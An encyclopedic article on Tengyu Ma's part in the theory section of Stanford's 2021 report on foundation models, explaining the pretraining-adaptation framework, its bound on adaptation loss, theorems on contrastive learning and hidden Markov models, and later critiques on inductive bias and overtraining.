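# Tengyu Ma and the theory section of Stanford's 2021 foundation models report

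## The report and Tengyu Ma's part in it

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* is a survey of a class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. More than 100 students, faculty and researchers at Stanford University published it in August 2021. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) define a foundation model as one trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The main text fills about 160 pages and has 26 sections. The five-page theory section is about why training a model on one broad task makes it easy to adapt to so many others. Tengyu Ma, who works on the mathematics of machine learning, is the last of that section's seven listed authors.

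### How the report came about

The report grew out of an informal group that formed at Stanford in March 2021. From the start, the group included AI researchers, people who wanted to use the new models in medicine or law, and others concerned with ethics or economics. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the discussions exposed many gaps in mutual understanding about how the technology worked, how companies developed it and how to think about the ethical questions, and no existing publication covered the whole subject. The group led to the founding of the Center for Research on Foundation Models, part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The center held a public workshop on 23 and 24 August.

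Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who directs the center, started the project and decided how to frame it. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student, led the writing with Liang, and Drew Hudson drew the figures. Six of the report's sections cover capabilities such as language and vision, three cover applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven cover technology and six cover society. Much of the text surveys work others had already published.

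The name "foundation models" was new. Liang told Tech Brew (2021) that it reflected how incomplete these models are, "just the foundation", with the rest of the house still to build, and that it did not imply praise, since the foundations were shaky. The name still caused a quarrel.

In 2021 companies built nearly all foundation models. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, the best-known one, and let only a limited pool of people use it. Training such a model from scratch cost far more than most academic groups could afford. The theory section opens by arguing that mathematical guidance on technical decisions is worth more than usual when experiments are so expensive.

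The text in circulation has been revised. Its theory section cites a 2022 paper, and its title page omits Dan Jurafsky and Isabelle Levent, who appear in the author list on the center's web page for the report. Some of what reads as a forecast from August 2021 in the theory section may therefore have been edited later.

### Pretraining and adaptation

BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, shows how the two phases work. In the first phase, pretraining, the researchers hid words in a huge body of text and trained the model to fill the gaps from the surrounding words, as in "I like ___ sprouts". Machine learning researchers call this training self-supervised, because the text itself contains the answers and nobody has to label it. Computer vision had used pretraining for at least a decade, but mostly on images that people had annotated by hand, so the cost of annotation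 limited pretraining in a way that it doesn't with raw text.

The model's average error at the gap-filling task is called its pretraining loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss. The task is a surrogate, valuable for what the model learns while doing it, since few people want a machine that fills gaps in sentences.

Adaptation is the second phase. Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones (the downstream task) and has perhaps a few thousand labelled reviews. Its engineers can run each review through BERT, take the features that the model computes internally (a long list of numbers for each text) and train a simple linear classifier on them. This is a linear probe, and it leaves BERT unchanged. Alternatively, they can add a small new layer on top and train everything, with BERT's own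 parameters starting from their pretrained values. This is fine-tuning, the standard method in 2021. In a third method, prompt-tuning, the model again stays fixed, and the engineers train a short series of vectors that go in front of every input. The theory section relies on the fact that, in all three methods, an algorithm searches for the settings that give the lowest error on the labelled examples.

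By 2021 this approach dominated language research. Bommasani and colleagues report that almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a few models, including BERT, which Google used in its search engine.

GPT-3 introduced a way to adapt a model without such a search. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next word of a text and gave it 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. A user who wanted it to judge film reviews could write a prompt containing a description of the task, or a few reviews with their verdicts, followed by a new review. The model would then continue the text with a verdict, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and according to the report nobody had trained GPT-3 for it or expected it. It was also erratic. In one experiment described in the report's interpretability section, GPT-3's accuracy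 at judging reviews changed when the researchers ended the prompt with "My overall feeling was that the movie was" instead of "Her sentiment towards the film was".

Elsewhere in the report, "adaptation" has a wider sense that includes the work a company does before releasing a product, when it builds a whole system around the model, with filters for toxic language, hand-written rules and checks against reliable documents. Liang, Bommasani and their co-authors also place training and adaptation in a chain of five stages that begins with the people who create the data and ends with deployment to the public. The theory section covers only training and adaptation, and it treats adaptation only as fitting a model to a task. Its mathematics therefore doesn't cover whether a filter works or whether anyone should deploy the product.

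### Ma's work up to 2021

Ma is an assistant professor of computer science and statistics at Stanford. Stanford HAI's faculty page, *Tengyu Ma*, still listed Ma in that post in 2026. Ma works on learning theory, the study of when a rule fitted to a finite sample will also work on other data. Stanford University's *Tengyu Ma*, a profile from 2023–24, lists a best paper award from the 2018 Conference on Learning Theory, a 2021 Sloan fellowship, and courses in machine learning and its theory.

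Classical learning theory is mostly about labelled data, with training and test examples drawn from the same source. In 2020 and 2021 Ma wrote several papers on what a model can learn without labels. A 2020 paper with Colin Wei and others analysed self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses about unlabelled examples. HaoChen, Wei, Gaidon and Ma (2021) analysed contrastive learning, a form of pretraining common for images, in which the model sees two altered copies of the same picture and learns to give them similar features. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) studied language models under the simplifying assumption that a process with hidden variables generates the text.

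All three papers are among the nineteen that the theory section lists at the start as recent progress. The seven authors rely most on the one about contrastive learning. They use it as an example of their framework and as an improvement on the data assumptions of earlier work. They also credit it with introducing tools from graph theory, and suggest that a toy problem from it could be used to compare different analyses. Its first author, Jeff HaoChen, was Ma's doctoral student. Ma also co-advised Michael Xie, the theory section's second author. The section's discussion of in-context learning draws on another 2021 paper, by Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma, three of whom also co-wrote the section.

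The section is thus partly a survey of a small field by people who were building it. That is common in surveys and no reason to distrust the mathematics. But the framework's fit with its authors' own results is to be expected, so it is weak evidence that the framework describes foundation models in general, and later results are a better test.

### What can be credited to Ma

Each of the report's 26 sections has its own author line. The line for the theory section, numbered 4.10, lists Aditi Raghunathan, Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Niladri Chatterji, Rohan Taori, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Ma, in that order. The last places on a machine learning paper often go to senior researchers, and Hashimoto and Ma were both assistant professors at the time. Neither the order of names nor the report's note on author contributions shows who wrote which paragraph. According to the note, a subset of the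 authors wrote each section, but many discussions ran across sections, so the actual contributors to a section were generally a broader group than the people named on it. Not all the authors hold all the views in the report, according to the same note.

The framework in section 4.10 is therefore the joint work of seven people. It would be wrong to call it Ma's framework, though Ma's earlier papers clearly contributed to it. The usual citation leaves out the names of all seven. On the center's web page, Bommasani and colleagues ask readers to cite a section by its number under the name of the whole report, so a reference to the theory section appears as "Bommasani et al., 2021, §4.10".

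Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the report's section on AI safety and alignment, which discusses deceptive models and failures on a catastrophic scale. Ma is not a named author of that section. Ma's home page at Stanford University lists broad research interests, including deep learning, reinforcement learning, pretraining and foundation models, robustness, optimization and high-dimensional statistics, but not AI risk. Ma may well have views on AI risk that a list of research interests wouldn't show, but being one of more than a hundred people named on the report's title page is no evidence of what those views are. The report's warnings belong to the people who signed the sections in which they appear, or to the report as a whole.

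The workshop talk is more clearly Ma's own. Stanford CRFM (2021) scheduled it for ten minutes on 23 August, in a session on technological foundations, between talks by Chelsea Finn on robots and Hashimoto on the gap-filling task used to train BERT. Its title, "Theory for Foundations Models: Analysis Framework, Recent Results, and Challenges", closely matches the plan of the written section, which sets out a framework, places recent results within it and ends with two problems under the heading "Challenge", namely in-context learning and the lack of suitable mathematical tools. The session's closing panel included Sanjeev Arora of Princeton. The theory section credits a 2019 paper by Arora and several co-authors with pioneering work on the section's main question.

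### Later work on the same subject

Ma kept working on the subject after 2021. In 2023 Kumar, Ma and colleagues organized *Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models*, a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Four of its nine organizers (Kumar, Ma, Raghunathan and Xie) had co-written the theory section, and Liang was also an organizer. The workshop's title includes the word "empirical", whereas the 2021 section contains no experiments of its own.

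The material also became part of CS229, Stanford's general course on machine learning. *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2023) includes a chapter called "Self-supervised learning and foundation models", which uses the vocabulary of the disputed report from two years earlier. The chapter comes at the end of the part on unsupervised learning, after much older methods such as clustering and principal components analysis. It starts with pretraining and adaptation, the same two phases as in the report, and goes on to methods for images, large language models and in-context learning.

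Ma also took part in a larger Stanford project on foundation models, led by Liang. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* (2024) lists Ma as one of fourteen lead investigators. The work it presents includes a paper by Xie, Liang, Ma and seven others on how to choose the mixture of data for pretraining. This practical problem is related to a question in the theory section, where the authors suggest that the diversity of the pretraining data may help determine whether adaptation succeeds.

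A lecture Ma gave at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, is even more closely connected to the section. Class Central lists it as *Understanding Generalization from Pre-training Loss to Downstream Tasks*, which is nearly the section's central question. Ma focused on the case of unlimited pretraining data, which removes the usual statistical problem of a finite sample and leaves the harder problem of how success at one task can carry over to another.

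## The theory section's question: why pretraining makes adaptation work

Section 4.10 of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" calls for theory that reduces the need for expensive experiments, establishes what foundation models can't do, and explains results that surprised researchers.

A foundation model trains on one task with one kind of data and then has to do well at another. Theorists had studied such transfer before, but typically with labelled data for pretraining and a fixed number of target tasks. Existing theory therefore didn't fit foundation models well, since they may learn from unlabelled data and people may adapt them to almost anything.

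### From pretraining loss to downstream loss

Write θ for a model's parameters, x for one piece of raw data and ℓ_pre(x; θ) for the model's loss on it. The population pretraining loss is the average over the whole distribution p_pre from which the data come:

L_pre(θ) = E[ℓ_pre(x; θ)], with x drawn from p_pre

Nobody can compute this number exactly for natural text, because it covers every text that could occur. Training instead minimizes the average over a large sample, and θ̂ denotes the resulting parameters.

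Adaptation then chooses some further settings, γ. Let L_adapt(γ, θ̂) be the average loss on the downstream task over its whole distribution, and L̂_adapt(γ, θ̂) the average over the few labelled examples that the engineer has. The engineer's algorithm picks

γ_task = the γ in Γ with the lowest L̂_adapt(γ, θ̂), subject to C(γ; θ̂) ≤ c₀

Here Γ is the set of settings the method can reach, C measures how complex a setting is, and c₀ is the limit on complexity. Without a limit, a search with few examples could easily find settings that fit those examples by luck.

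In a linear probe, γ is a list of weights, one for each of the model's k features, and C can be the overall size of the weights. In prompt-tuning, γ is the short series of vectors in front of the input, and a cap on their size is optional because there are so few of them. In fine-tuning, γ contains every parameter of the model plus the new layer, and there is no explicit limit. The theory section assumes that training which starts from θ̂ tends to stay near θ̂, and lets C stand for that tendency, whose exact form depends on the optimization algorithm and was still a research problem. This C is needed because if fine-tuning could search all parameter values without restriction, the best result would be the same from any starting point, and pretraining would drop out of the formula.

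The minimal adaptation loss is the lowest loss that the method could reach with unlimited labelled data:

L_adapt∗(θ̂) = the minimum of L_adapt(γ, θ̂) over the same allowed γ

Call the setting that achieves it γ∗. The engineer ends up with γ_task instead, which looked best on the sample. To see how much worse it can be, leave out θ̂ and the subscript "adapt" for brevity, and split the difference into three gaps:

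L(γ_task) − L(γ∗) = {L(γ_task) − L̂(γ_task)} + {L̂(γ_task) − L̂(γ∗)} + {L̂(γ∗) − L(γ∗)}

The middle gap can't be positive, because γ_task has the lowest loss on the sample of all allowed settings, γ∗ included. Dropping it gives the report's inequality (6):

L_adapt(γ_task, θ̂) ≤ L_adapt∗(θ̂) + generalization error

The generalization error is the sum of the first and third gaps, as explained in a footnote in the section. Each is the difference between a loss on the sample and the same loss on the whole distribution. The third is like the error of an opinion poll, because γ∗ doesn't depend on which examples the engineer collected. The first is harder to control, because the algorithm chose γ_task to do well on those same examples.

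Both gaps fall under ordinary learning theory, as does the difference between the pretraining loss on the sample and on the population. Why deep networks generalize at all was still an open question in 2021, and the seven authors leave it to others. For a linear probe, though, the adaptation side is fairly well understood.

The derivation also uses no fact about pretraining. Inequality (6) would hold even for a network with random parameters, though its minimal adaptation loss would be large. Pretraining can therefore affect the bound only through L_adapt∗(θ̂) and the number of examples adaptation needs. The one new question that remains is when and why a small population pretraining loss implies a small minimal adaptation loss. The theory section calls this link the pretraining-adaptation interface. It matters in practice because engineers have used the pretraining loss to choose models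 and decide when to stop training, according to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

Ma and his coauthors expect the answer to depend on how diverse the pretraining data are and how far the task's data differ from them. They also expect the network's architecture to matter, because a low pretraining loss doesn't by itself reveal what the middle layers compute. The complexity limit is relevant because simple settings need few labelled examples, so a full answer would explain why good pretraining makes simple settings sufficient. The pretraining loss that best predicts adaptation may not be the one that engineers minimize, and the framework allows theorists to substitute another. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the framework hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failed prediction on the choice of loss.

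### Two models with the same pretraining loss

An invented example, not from the Stanford report, shows that pretraining doesn't always make adaptation work. In a simple language, four equally frequent inputs are each always followed by a different token (a word or piece of a word). A model gives each input two features, which place it at a corner of a square, and predicts the next token by comparing those features with a vector stored for each token. The downstream task is to tell two positive inputs from two negative ones. Model A places the positive inputs at the two left-hand corners, while Model B places them at diagonally opposite corners.

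The two models have the same pretraining loss. Model B is model A with one positive input and one negative input swapped, along with the vectors of their tokens. Every input still has the same relation to its own token and to the other three, and all four are equally frequent, so the average error does not change. Making the token vectors longer can bring either model's loss as close to zero as one likes.

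A linear probe separates the classes with a straight line, which here needn't pass through the centre of the square. A vertical line separates them for model A. No line can for model B, because the centre is the midpoint of the two positive inputs and also of the two negative ones, so the centre would have to be on both sides of the line. The best probe separates one positive input from the rest and misclassifies the other. Suppose the generalization error is 0.05 in both cases.

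| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | same as B | same as A |
| Errors of the best linear probe | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Minimal adaptation loss | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalization error (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bound from inequality (6) | 0.05 | 0.30 |

More labelled data would reduce the 0.05 but would not change the 0.25. A different adaptation method could remove the 0.25. If the probe also received the product of the two features, it would classify all four inputs correctly in model B. The minimal adaptation loss therefore depends on both the model and the adaptation method. Any theorem about the interface needs an assumption that excludes cases like model B with a linear probe.

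### The strongest case: contrastive learning

The best example of such a theorem concerns images. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei, Ma and a colleague (2021) proved that a linear probe on features learned by contrastive training succeeds under stated conditions on the data. Contrastive training gives similar features to two altered copies of a photograph (cropped, blurred or recoloured) and pushes the features of unrelated photographs apart. Some earlier proofs assumed that the two copies are statistically independent given their class, such as "dog". That is far from true, because two crops of one photograph share much more than their class.

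HaoChen and colleagues replaced this assumption with one about a graph. In their augmentation graph, every possible altered image is a point. Two points share an edge if the same photograph can produce both, and the edge's weight is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph produces that pair. Images of two very different French bulldogs may share no edge, but a chain of images of other French bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them. Edges between images of dogs and images of cats are very rare. The graph covers the whole population of images. A graph of the training set alone would have almost no edges, since two photographs in it hardly ever share an altered copy.

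The features f(x) of an image x come from minimizing the spectral contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2·E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

x and x⁺ are copies of the same photograph, and x⁻ is a copy of one drawn independently. The product f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) is large when the two lists of features are long and point in similar directions, so the first term lowers the loss when copies of the same photograph agree, while the second raises it when the features of unrelated images overlap. Up to a constant, this loss equals the squared difference between a normalized table of the graph's edge weights and a table built from the features. The features that minimize it reproduce the leading k eigenvectors of the first table, up to changes that don't affect a linear probe. Spectral clustering, a classical method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors. The network therefore learns the groups without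 anyone building the graph, which would be too large to construct.

The theorem needs two assumptions about the data. One is that the graph has at most m clusters: however one divides it into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a fraction ρ or more of its edge weight leading out of it. The other is that a classifier could recognize the class of the original photograph from an altered copy, with an error rate of at most α. (There is also a technical condition that the network can represent a minimizer of the loss.) With r classes and at least 2r features, Theorem 3.8 then gives

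ℰ(f_pop∗) ≤ Õ(α / ρ_⌊k/2⌋²)

The left side is the error of the best linear probe on features that minimize the population loss. This error is a minimal adaptation loss in the report's sense. On the right, ρ_⌊k/2⌋ is the same measure of connection for a division into ⌊k/2⌋ parts, where k is the number of features, and Õ hides constants and logarithms of k. If k is more than 2m, the bound becomes Õ(α/ρ²). With α = 0.0001, the ratio is 0.01 when ρ = 0.1, but it rises to 1 when ρ = 0.01, which is useless as a limit on an error rate.

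In rough terms, when α is small, few edges cross between classes, so the label seldom changes along an edge. The leading eigenvectors are the patterns that change least along edges. If the clusters are well connected, the remaining eigenvectors change much more, so the labels can contain little of them, and a weighted sum of the leading eigenvectors can approximate the labels.

This also explains the failure in the square, where four unconnected inputs had only two features. The condition on k would require more than eight. With that many, the spectral loss would give each isolated input its own direction, and a linear probe could pick out any two. Downstream classes may also combine clusters, so features that separate breeds will also separate dogs from cats.

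HaoChen and colleagues extended the result to finite data. If the gap between eigenvalues is large enough, the downstream error grows at most in proportion to how far the pretraining loss is above its minimum. The number of labelled examples needed depends on the number of features and classes but not on the complexity of the network, which states precisely how pretraining reduces the need for labels. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi and Dominé (2026) studied a simpler model in which pretraining is principal component analysis and adaptation is linear regression. The most compressed features worked best when unlabelled data were abundant and labelled data scarce, but more features worked better when pretraining data were limited.

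The new loss also worked on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a linear probe on its features reached 92.07% accuracy after 800 passes through the data. In the paper's own runs of two popular methods, SimCLR reached 90.60% and SimSiam 91.40%. On the larger ImageNet collection, the new loss did slightly worse than SimSiam. So a loss designed for a proof can compete with established ones, but the experiments don't test the bound, because they don't measure α or ρ. α is plausibly tiny, since a picture of a husky and one of a Birman cat will almost never yield the same altered image, but the size of ρ for real photographs is much harder to judge.

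The theorem assumes that the pretraining images and the task's images come from the same population, so it avoids much of the report's central difficulty, which is that a task's data can differ from the pretraining data. It also applies to any minimizer of the loss, so it does not account for implicit bias, a training algorithm's tendency to pick some solutions over others that have the same loss. HaoChen and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

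### Text from a hidden Markov model

For language, *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* assumes that text is generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through a series of hidden states and emits one token from each. The correct label for a text is a linear rule applied to the probabilities of the possible initial states, given the text. The paper also assumes that pretraining has succeeded completely, so the language model gives the exact probability of every token that could fill a gap. Wei, Xie and Ma proved that a linear classifier on these output probabilities can then get every label right, provided that no state's list of token probabilities is a weighted sum of the other states' lists. This condition makes it possible to recover the state probabilities from the token probabilities. It fails whenever hidden states outnumber the tokens in the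 vocabulary, which Wei, Xie and Ma expect in realistic settings. If the engineer also trains a prompt, the condition has to hold only for the states that matter to the task (with a further requirement on which states can follow which), because a suitable prompt rules out the rest. In simulations with a vocabulary of ten tokens, prompt-tuning beat the linear classifier alone at all six numbers of hidden states tested, from 4 to 30, and helped most when states outnumbered tokens.

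The proof is exact but covers only a perfect language model. Unlike the contrastive result, it does not estimate how quickly label errors increase as the pretraining loss rises above its minimum. It also does not cover fine-tuning, because it treats the pretrained model as a black box and fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

### Where the framework stops

Inequality (6) doesn't cover in-context learning, as the theory section's seven authors acknowledge. In-context learning changes no parameters, so there is no γ to choose and no adaptation loss to minimize. They think part of their approach can still apply, in which theorists first ask what a model would learn from unlimited pretraining data and then deal with finite samples. But they acknowledge that in-context learning, and abilities nobody had yet discovered, may require theorists to look inside the network.

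The omission matters more now than it did in 2021. In the May 2026 version of their lecture notes, Ng and Ma write that modern language models make linear probes for downstream tasks "much less needed", although engineers still use the features widely to search large collections of documents. Both theorems above mainly concern linear classifiers on a fixed model. The framework still applies to fine-tuning, but its complexity limit is hardest to specify there.

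The authors also worried about finding assumptions about data that are true of real text or images and simple enough to reason with. They knew of few tools for connecting the structure of data to the features a model learns. Spectral graph theory had worked for contrastive learning, and direct calculation had worked only for relatively simple processes with hidden variables. To compare analyses, they suggested a toy problem called a mixture of manifolds, in which each class is a curved surface in a high-dimensional space and altered copies of a data point differ from the original by a little random noise. HaoChen and colleagues proved that a linear probe has a small error on this problem even when the noise is much smaller than the spread of the data. The authors asked for better test problems for language.

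Theorists still lack a precise account of how the pretraining loss, the data and the learned features together determine downstream performance, according to *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, a paper accepted for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The paper develops a theory for the case in which adaptation is linear regression and the data for both pretraining and adaptation grow without limit.

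## Does a low pretraining loss explain good adaptation?

The theory section left open the question of when a small pretraining loss leads to a small minimal adaptation loss, and its authors expected the architecture and the training method to matter. But the main theorems they relied on use only the loss and the structure of the data, and treat the network as a black box. Two networks with the same pretraining loss can have features that are not equally useful for adaptation, as in the invented example with four inputs at the corners of a square. Later research has largely examined whether this happens in real networks and how much it matters.

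### The architecture objection

About six months after the report, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argued in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that a theory can't adequately explain the success of contrastive learning if it leaves out the architecture and the training algorithm. Sanjeev Arora, who had been on the panel at the Stanford workshop, was a coauthor.

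In their simplest case, each input is a list of D numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. To make an altered copy, they multiply all the other numbers by a random factor between 0 and 1. This leaves the numbers that determine the label unchanged. It also preserves the sign of every other number, so anyone can recover the original input from a copy. Copies of different inputs therefore never coincide, and the augmentation graph has no connections between them. Shuffling the features among the inputs would not raise the contrastive loss, but it would make the features useless for the task.

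| Features | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good minimizer of the loss | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad minimizer of the loss | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network, with a penalty on large parameters | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The trained model with the worst loss has the best accuracy. A linear map is too simple to represent the shuffled features, so it has to use the good ones.

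Saunshi and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Suppose copies of different inputs never coincide, inputs far outnumber features, and the task has two equally common classes. Then for any set of features, there is another whose loss is no higher but on which a linear probe does little better than guessing. Under these conditions, no bound that uses only the loss, the data and the number of features can be useful, including the 2021 bound of HaoChen and colleagues.

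Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 pictures of the same class an altered copy came from. On the CIFAR-10 collection, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This suggests that ρ, the measure of connection in the 2021 bound, may be very small for photographs. The result isn't conclusive, because 5,000 pictures are a sparse sample of the graph, and chains of other images could still connect them.

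In another of their experiments, which is harder to dismiss, they added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture so that copies of different pictures could never be identical. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer then reached a much lower contrastive loss than a convolutional network, but their features were nearly useless for classification, while the convolutional network remained accurate. With the standard alterations and no added pixels, all three architectures behaved similarly, so the objection matters most when the alterations are weak or unusual.

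HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accepted the criticism and changed the theory. Their main idea was to count only the clusters that the network can tell apart. A "minimal implementable cluster" is a group of images that the architecture can mark off from all others but can't split into well-separated parts. The data may contain a vast number of islands, but if the architecture can form only m such groups, m features are enough. For any task whose label is constant within each group, some linear classifier has a squared error of at most

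(α/β) · P_max / (P_min − α)

Here α is the probability that two copies of one image fall into different groups (the α in the 2021 theorem has a different meaning). β measures how well connected each group is, judged only by functions the network can compute. P_max and P_min are the probabilities of the largest and smallest groups. When P_max and P_min are about equal and α is much smaller than both, the bound is roughly α/β.

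A more general version of the theorem covers a close variant of the case with D numbers. If s of the numbers never change and one of them determines the label, a linear map with s features gives zero error. If the network can represent any function, some minimizers of the loss are useless even with 2^(D−1) features. With D = 20 and s = 3, 3 features are enough for the linear map, but 524,288 may not be enough for the unrestricted network.

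HaoChen and Ma also tested the main assumption on CIFAR-10. They estimated how often the best division into groups a network can make would separate copies of the same picture. For ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the figure was 0.053 with 10 groups and 0.459 with 300, so the network could form a few clean groups but not hundreds. Some increase is inevitable because each further group is at least as hard to separate. HaoChen and Ma call the test a crude surrogate.

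The new theory answers the objection, but its assumptions are about the data and the network together, so they are harder to check than assumptions about data alone. It also requires the number of features to equal the number of groups, and the guarantee can fail with more features. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) supports Saunshi and colleagues' basic point. According to the paper, when the training pairs aren't diverse enough, minimizing a contrastive loss doesn't recover the structure behind the data, however much data there is, unless the architecture or a similar constraint rules out the wrong solutions.

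### Equal loss, unequal accuracy

HaoChen and Ma left open the effect of the training algorithm. Ma had studied that question for language models a month earlier, with Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Xie and Ma, who both co-wrote the theory section, were helping to test whether a low loss explains good adaptation.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for natural text, so researchers can't tell whether models have reached it. Liu and colleagues therefore generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate. The first was a random grammar that builds sentences of up to 32 tokens as trees. Its downstream tasks, A, B and C, were to identify which of 50 grammatical symbols governs a span of 32, 16 or 8 tokens. The second was a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states, where the task was to identify the state at a given position.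 The third was OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens, where the tasks were two standard language tests, QNLI and SST-2. The minimum losses for the three sources were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865. Overfitting was not an issue, because they could generate as much text as they needed.

They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with 2 million to 730 million parameters on the first and third sources. On the second, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network. They found three ways to get different downstream accuracy from almost the same pretraining loss.

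One was to continue training after the loss had stopped falling, which kept improving accuracy. Another was to use a larger model. Among models at almost the same loss, larger size raised the accuracy of a linear probe by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. The third was to change the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues designed an adversarial method that kept the pretraining loss low while deliberately making the features worse for the downstream task. They also tested a "lookup table", which uses the exact probabilities of the missing tokens as features and so has a perfect loss. The results on the grammar, with transformers of 235 million parameters, were:

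| Features | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model shows only that bad solutions exist, since nobody would train a model that way. The lookup table is more informative. Its features are probabilities, which were enough for a linear classifier in the 2021 theorem of Wei, Xie and Ma about hidden Markov models. On text from a grammar, which the theorem doesn't cover, these features did much worse than the features of an ordinary transformer with a slightly higher loss. The transformer's internal features must therefore contain something useful that a linear classifier can't get from the probabilities.

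Liu and colleagues suggested that flatness explains the difference. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. They measured this with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all parameters. On grammar task C, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%. When they compared model sizes on the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

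They also proved why training might favour flat solutions. Even a perfect language model can't predict every token, so individual examples still push its parameters around after the average loss has reached its minimum. At the minimum, the covariance of these random pushes equals the Hessian. The pushes are therefore larger in directions of high curvature, and the parameters drift towards flatter places. When the learning rate η is very small, the path over about 1/η² steps approaches

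dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr[∇²L(θ)]

where Γ is the set of all solutions with the minimum loss and ∇_Γ is the gradient along that set. The proof assumes that Γ is smooth and connected, and it covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while many of the experiments used another algorithm, AdamW. A separate theorem connects flatness to adaptation, but only for a one-layer transformer on a language of matching brackets. There the flattest solution counts the brackets and adapts perfectly with high probability, while other solutions with the same loss can rely on random features that don't transfer.

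The effect was clearest very close to the minimum loss, which training on real text did not reach in 2022. For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the downstream data also came from the same distribution as the pretraining data. So Liu and colleagues had shown that the pretraining loss doesn't determine the minimal adaptation loss, but they hadn't shown that engineers training ordinary language models needed to take this into account.

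### When more pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provided evidence from larger models. Aditi Raghunathan, the first-listed author of the theory section, was a coauthor. The researchers took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tuned the learning rate separately for each. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on a set of reasoning questions, and overall it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

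Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". They saw it in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion. The saved versions also came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To separate the two, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and let the learning rate fall to zero in each. With longer pretraining, a fixed amount of random noise in a model's parameters did more damage, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

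A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning the nth feature, of strength σ_n, lowers the loss by σ_n². But it also increases the loss caused by adding noise with variance γ² to every parameter, by at least 2dγ²σ_n, where d is the network's width. Learning a feature with σ_n below 2dγ² therefore makes the noisy network worse. For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues proved that if the new task is different enough from pretraining, the pretraining loss measured after fine-tuning eventually rises with each extra feature. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained parameters delays the rise, but the model then fits the new task less well. This penalty plays the same role as the complexity limit C in the theory section's framework.

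Much of this damage is forgetting, where the model loses abilities it had before fine-tuning. Inequality (6) has no term for forgetting because it concerns one downstream task at a time. The fall in AlpacaEval scores is more directly relevant, since the engineers were adapting the model to follow instructions.

Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that longer pretraining helps, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues' result. Springer and colleagues explain that the 2022 experiments continued training after the loss had converged, which rarely happens when pretraining on web-scale text. Both results fit the idea that the loss doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its parameters.

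Several papers from 2026 support that idea. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the model sharper and more prone to forgetting. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the learning rate fell to zero in the same way for all of Springer and colleagues' small models. But in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained without lowering the learning rate were worse after pretraining and better after fine-tuning. Across the learning-rate schedules tested on a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between sharpness and performance after fine-tuning was −0.709.
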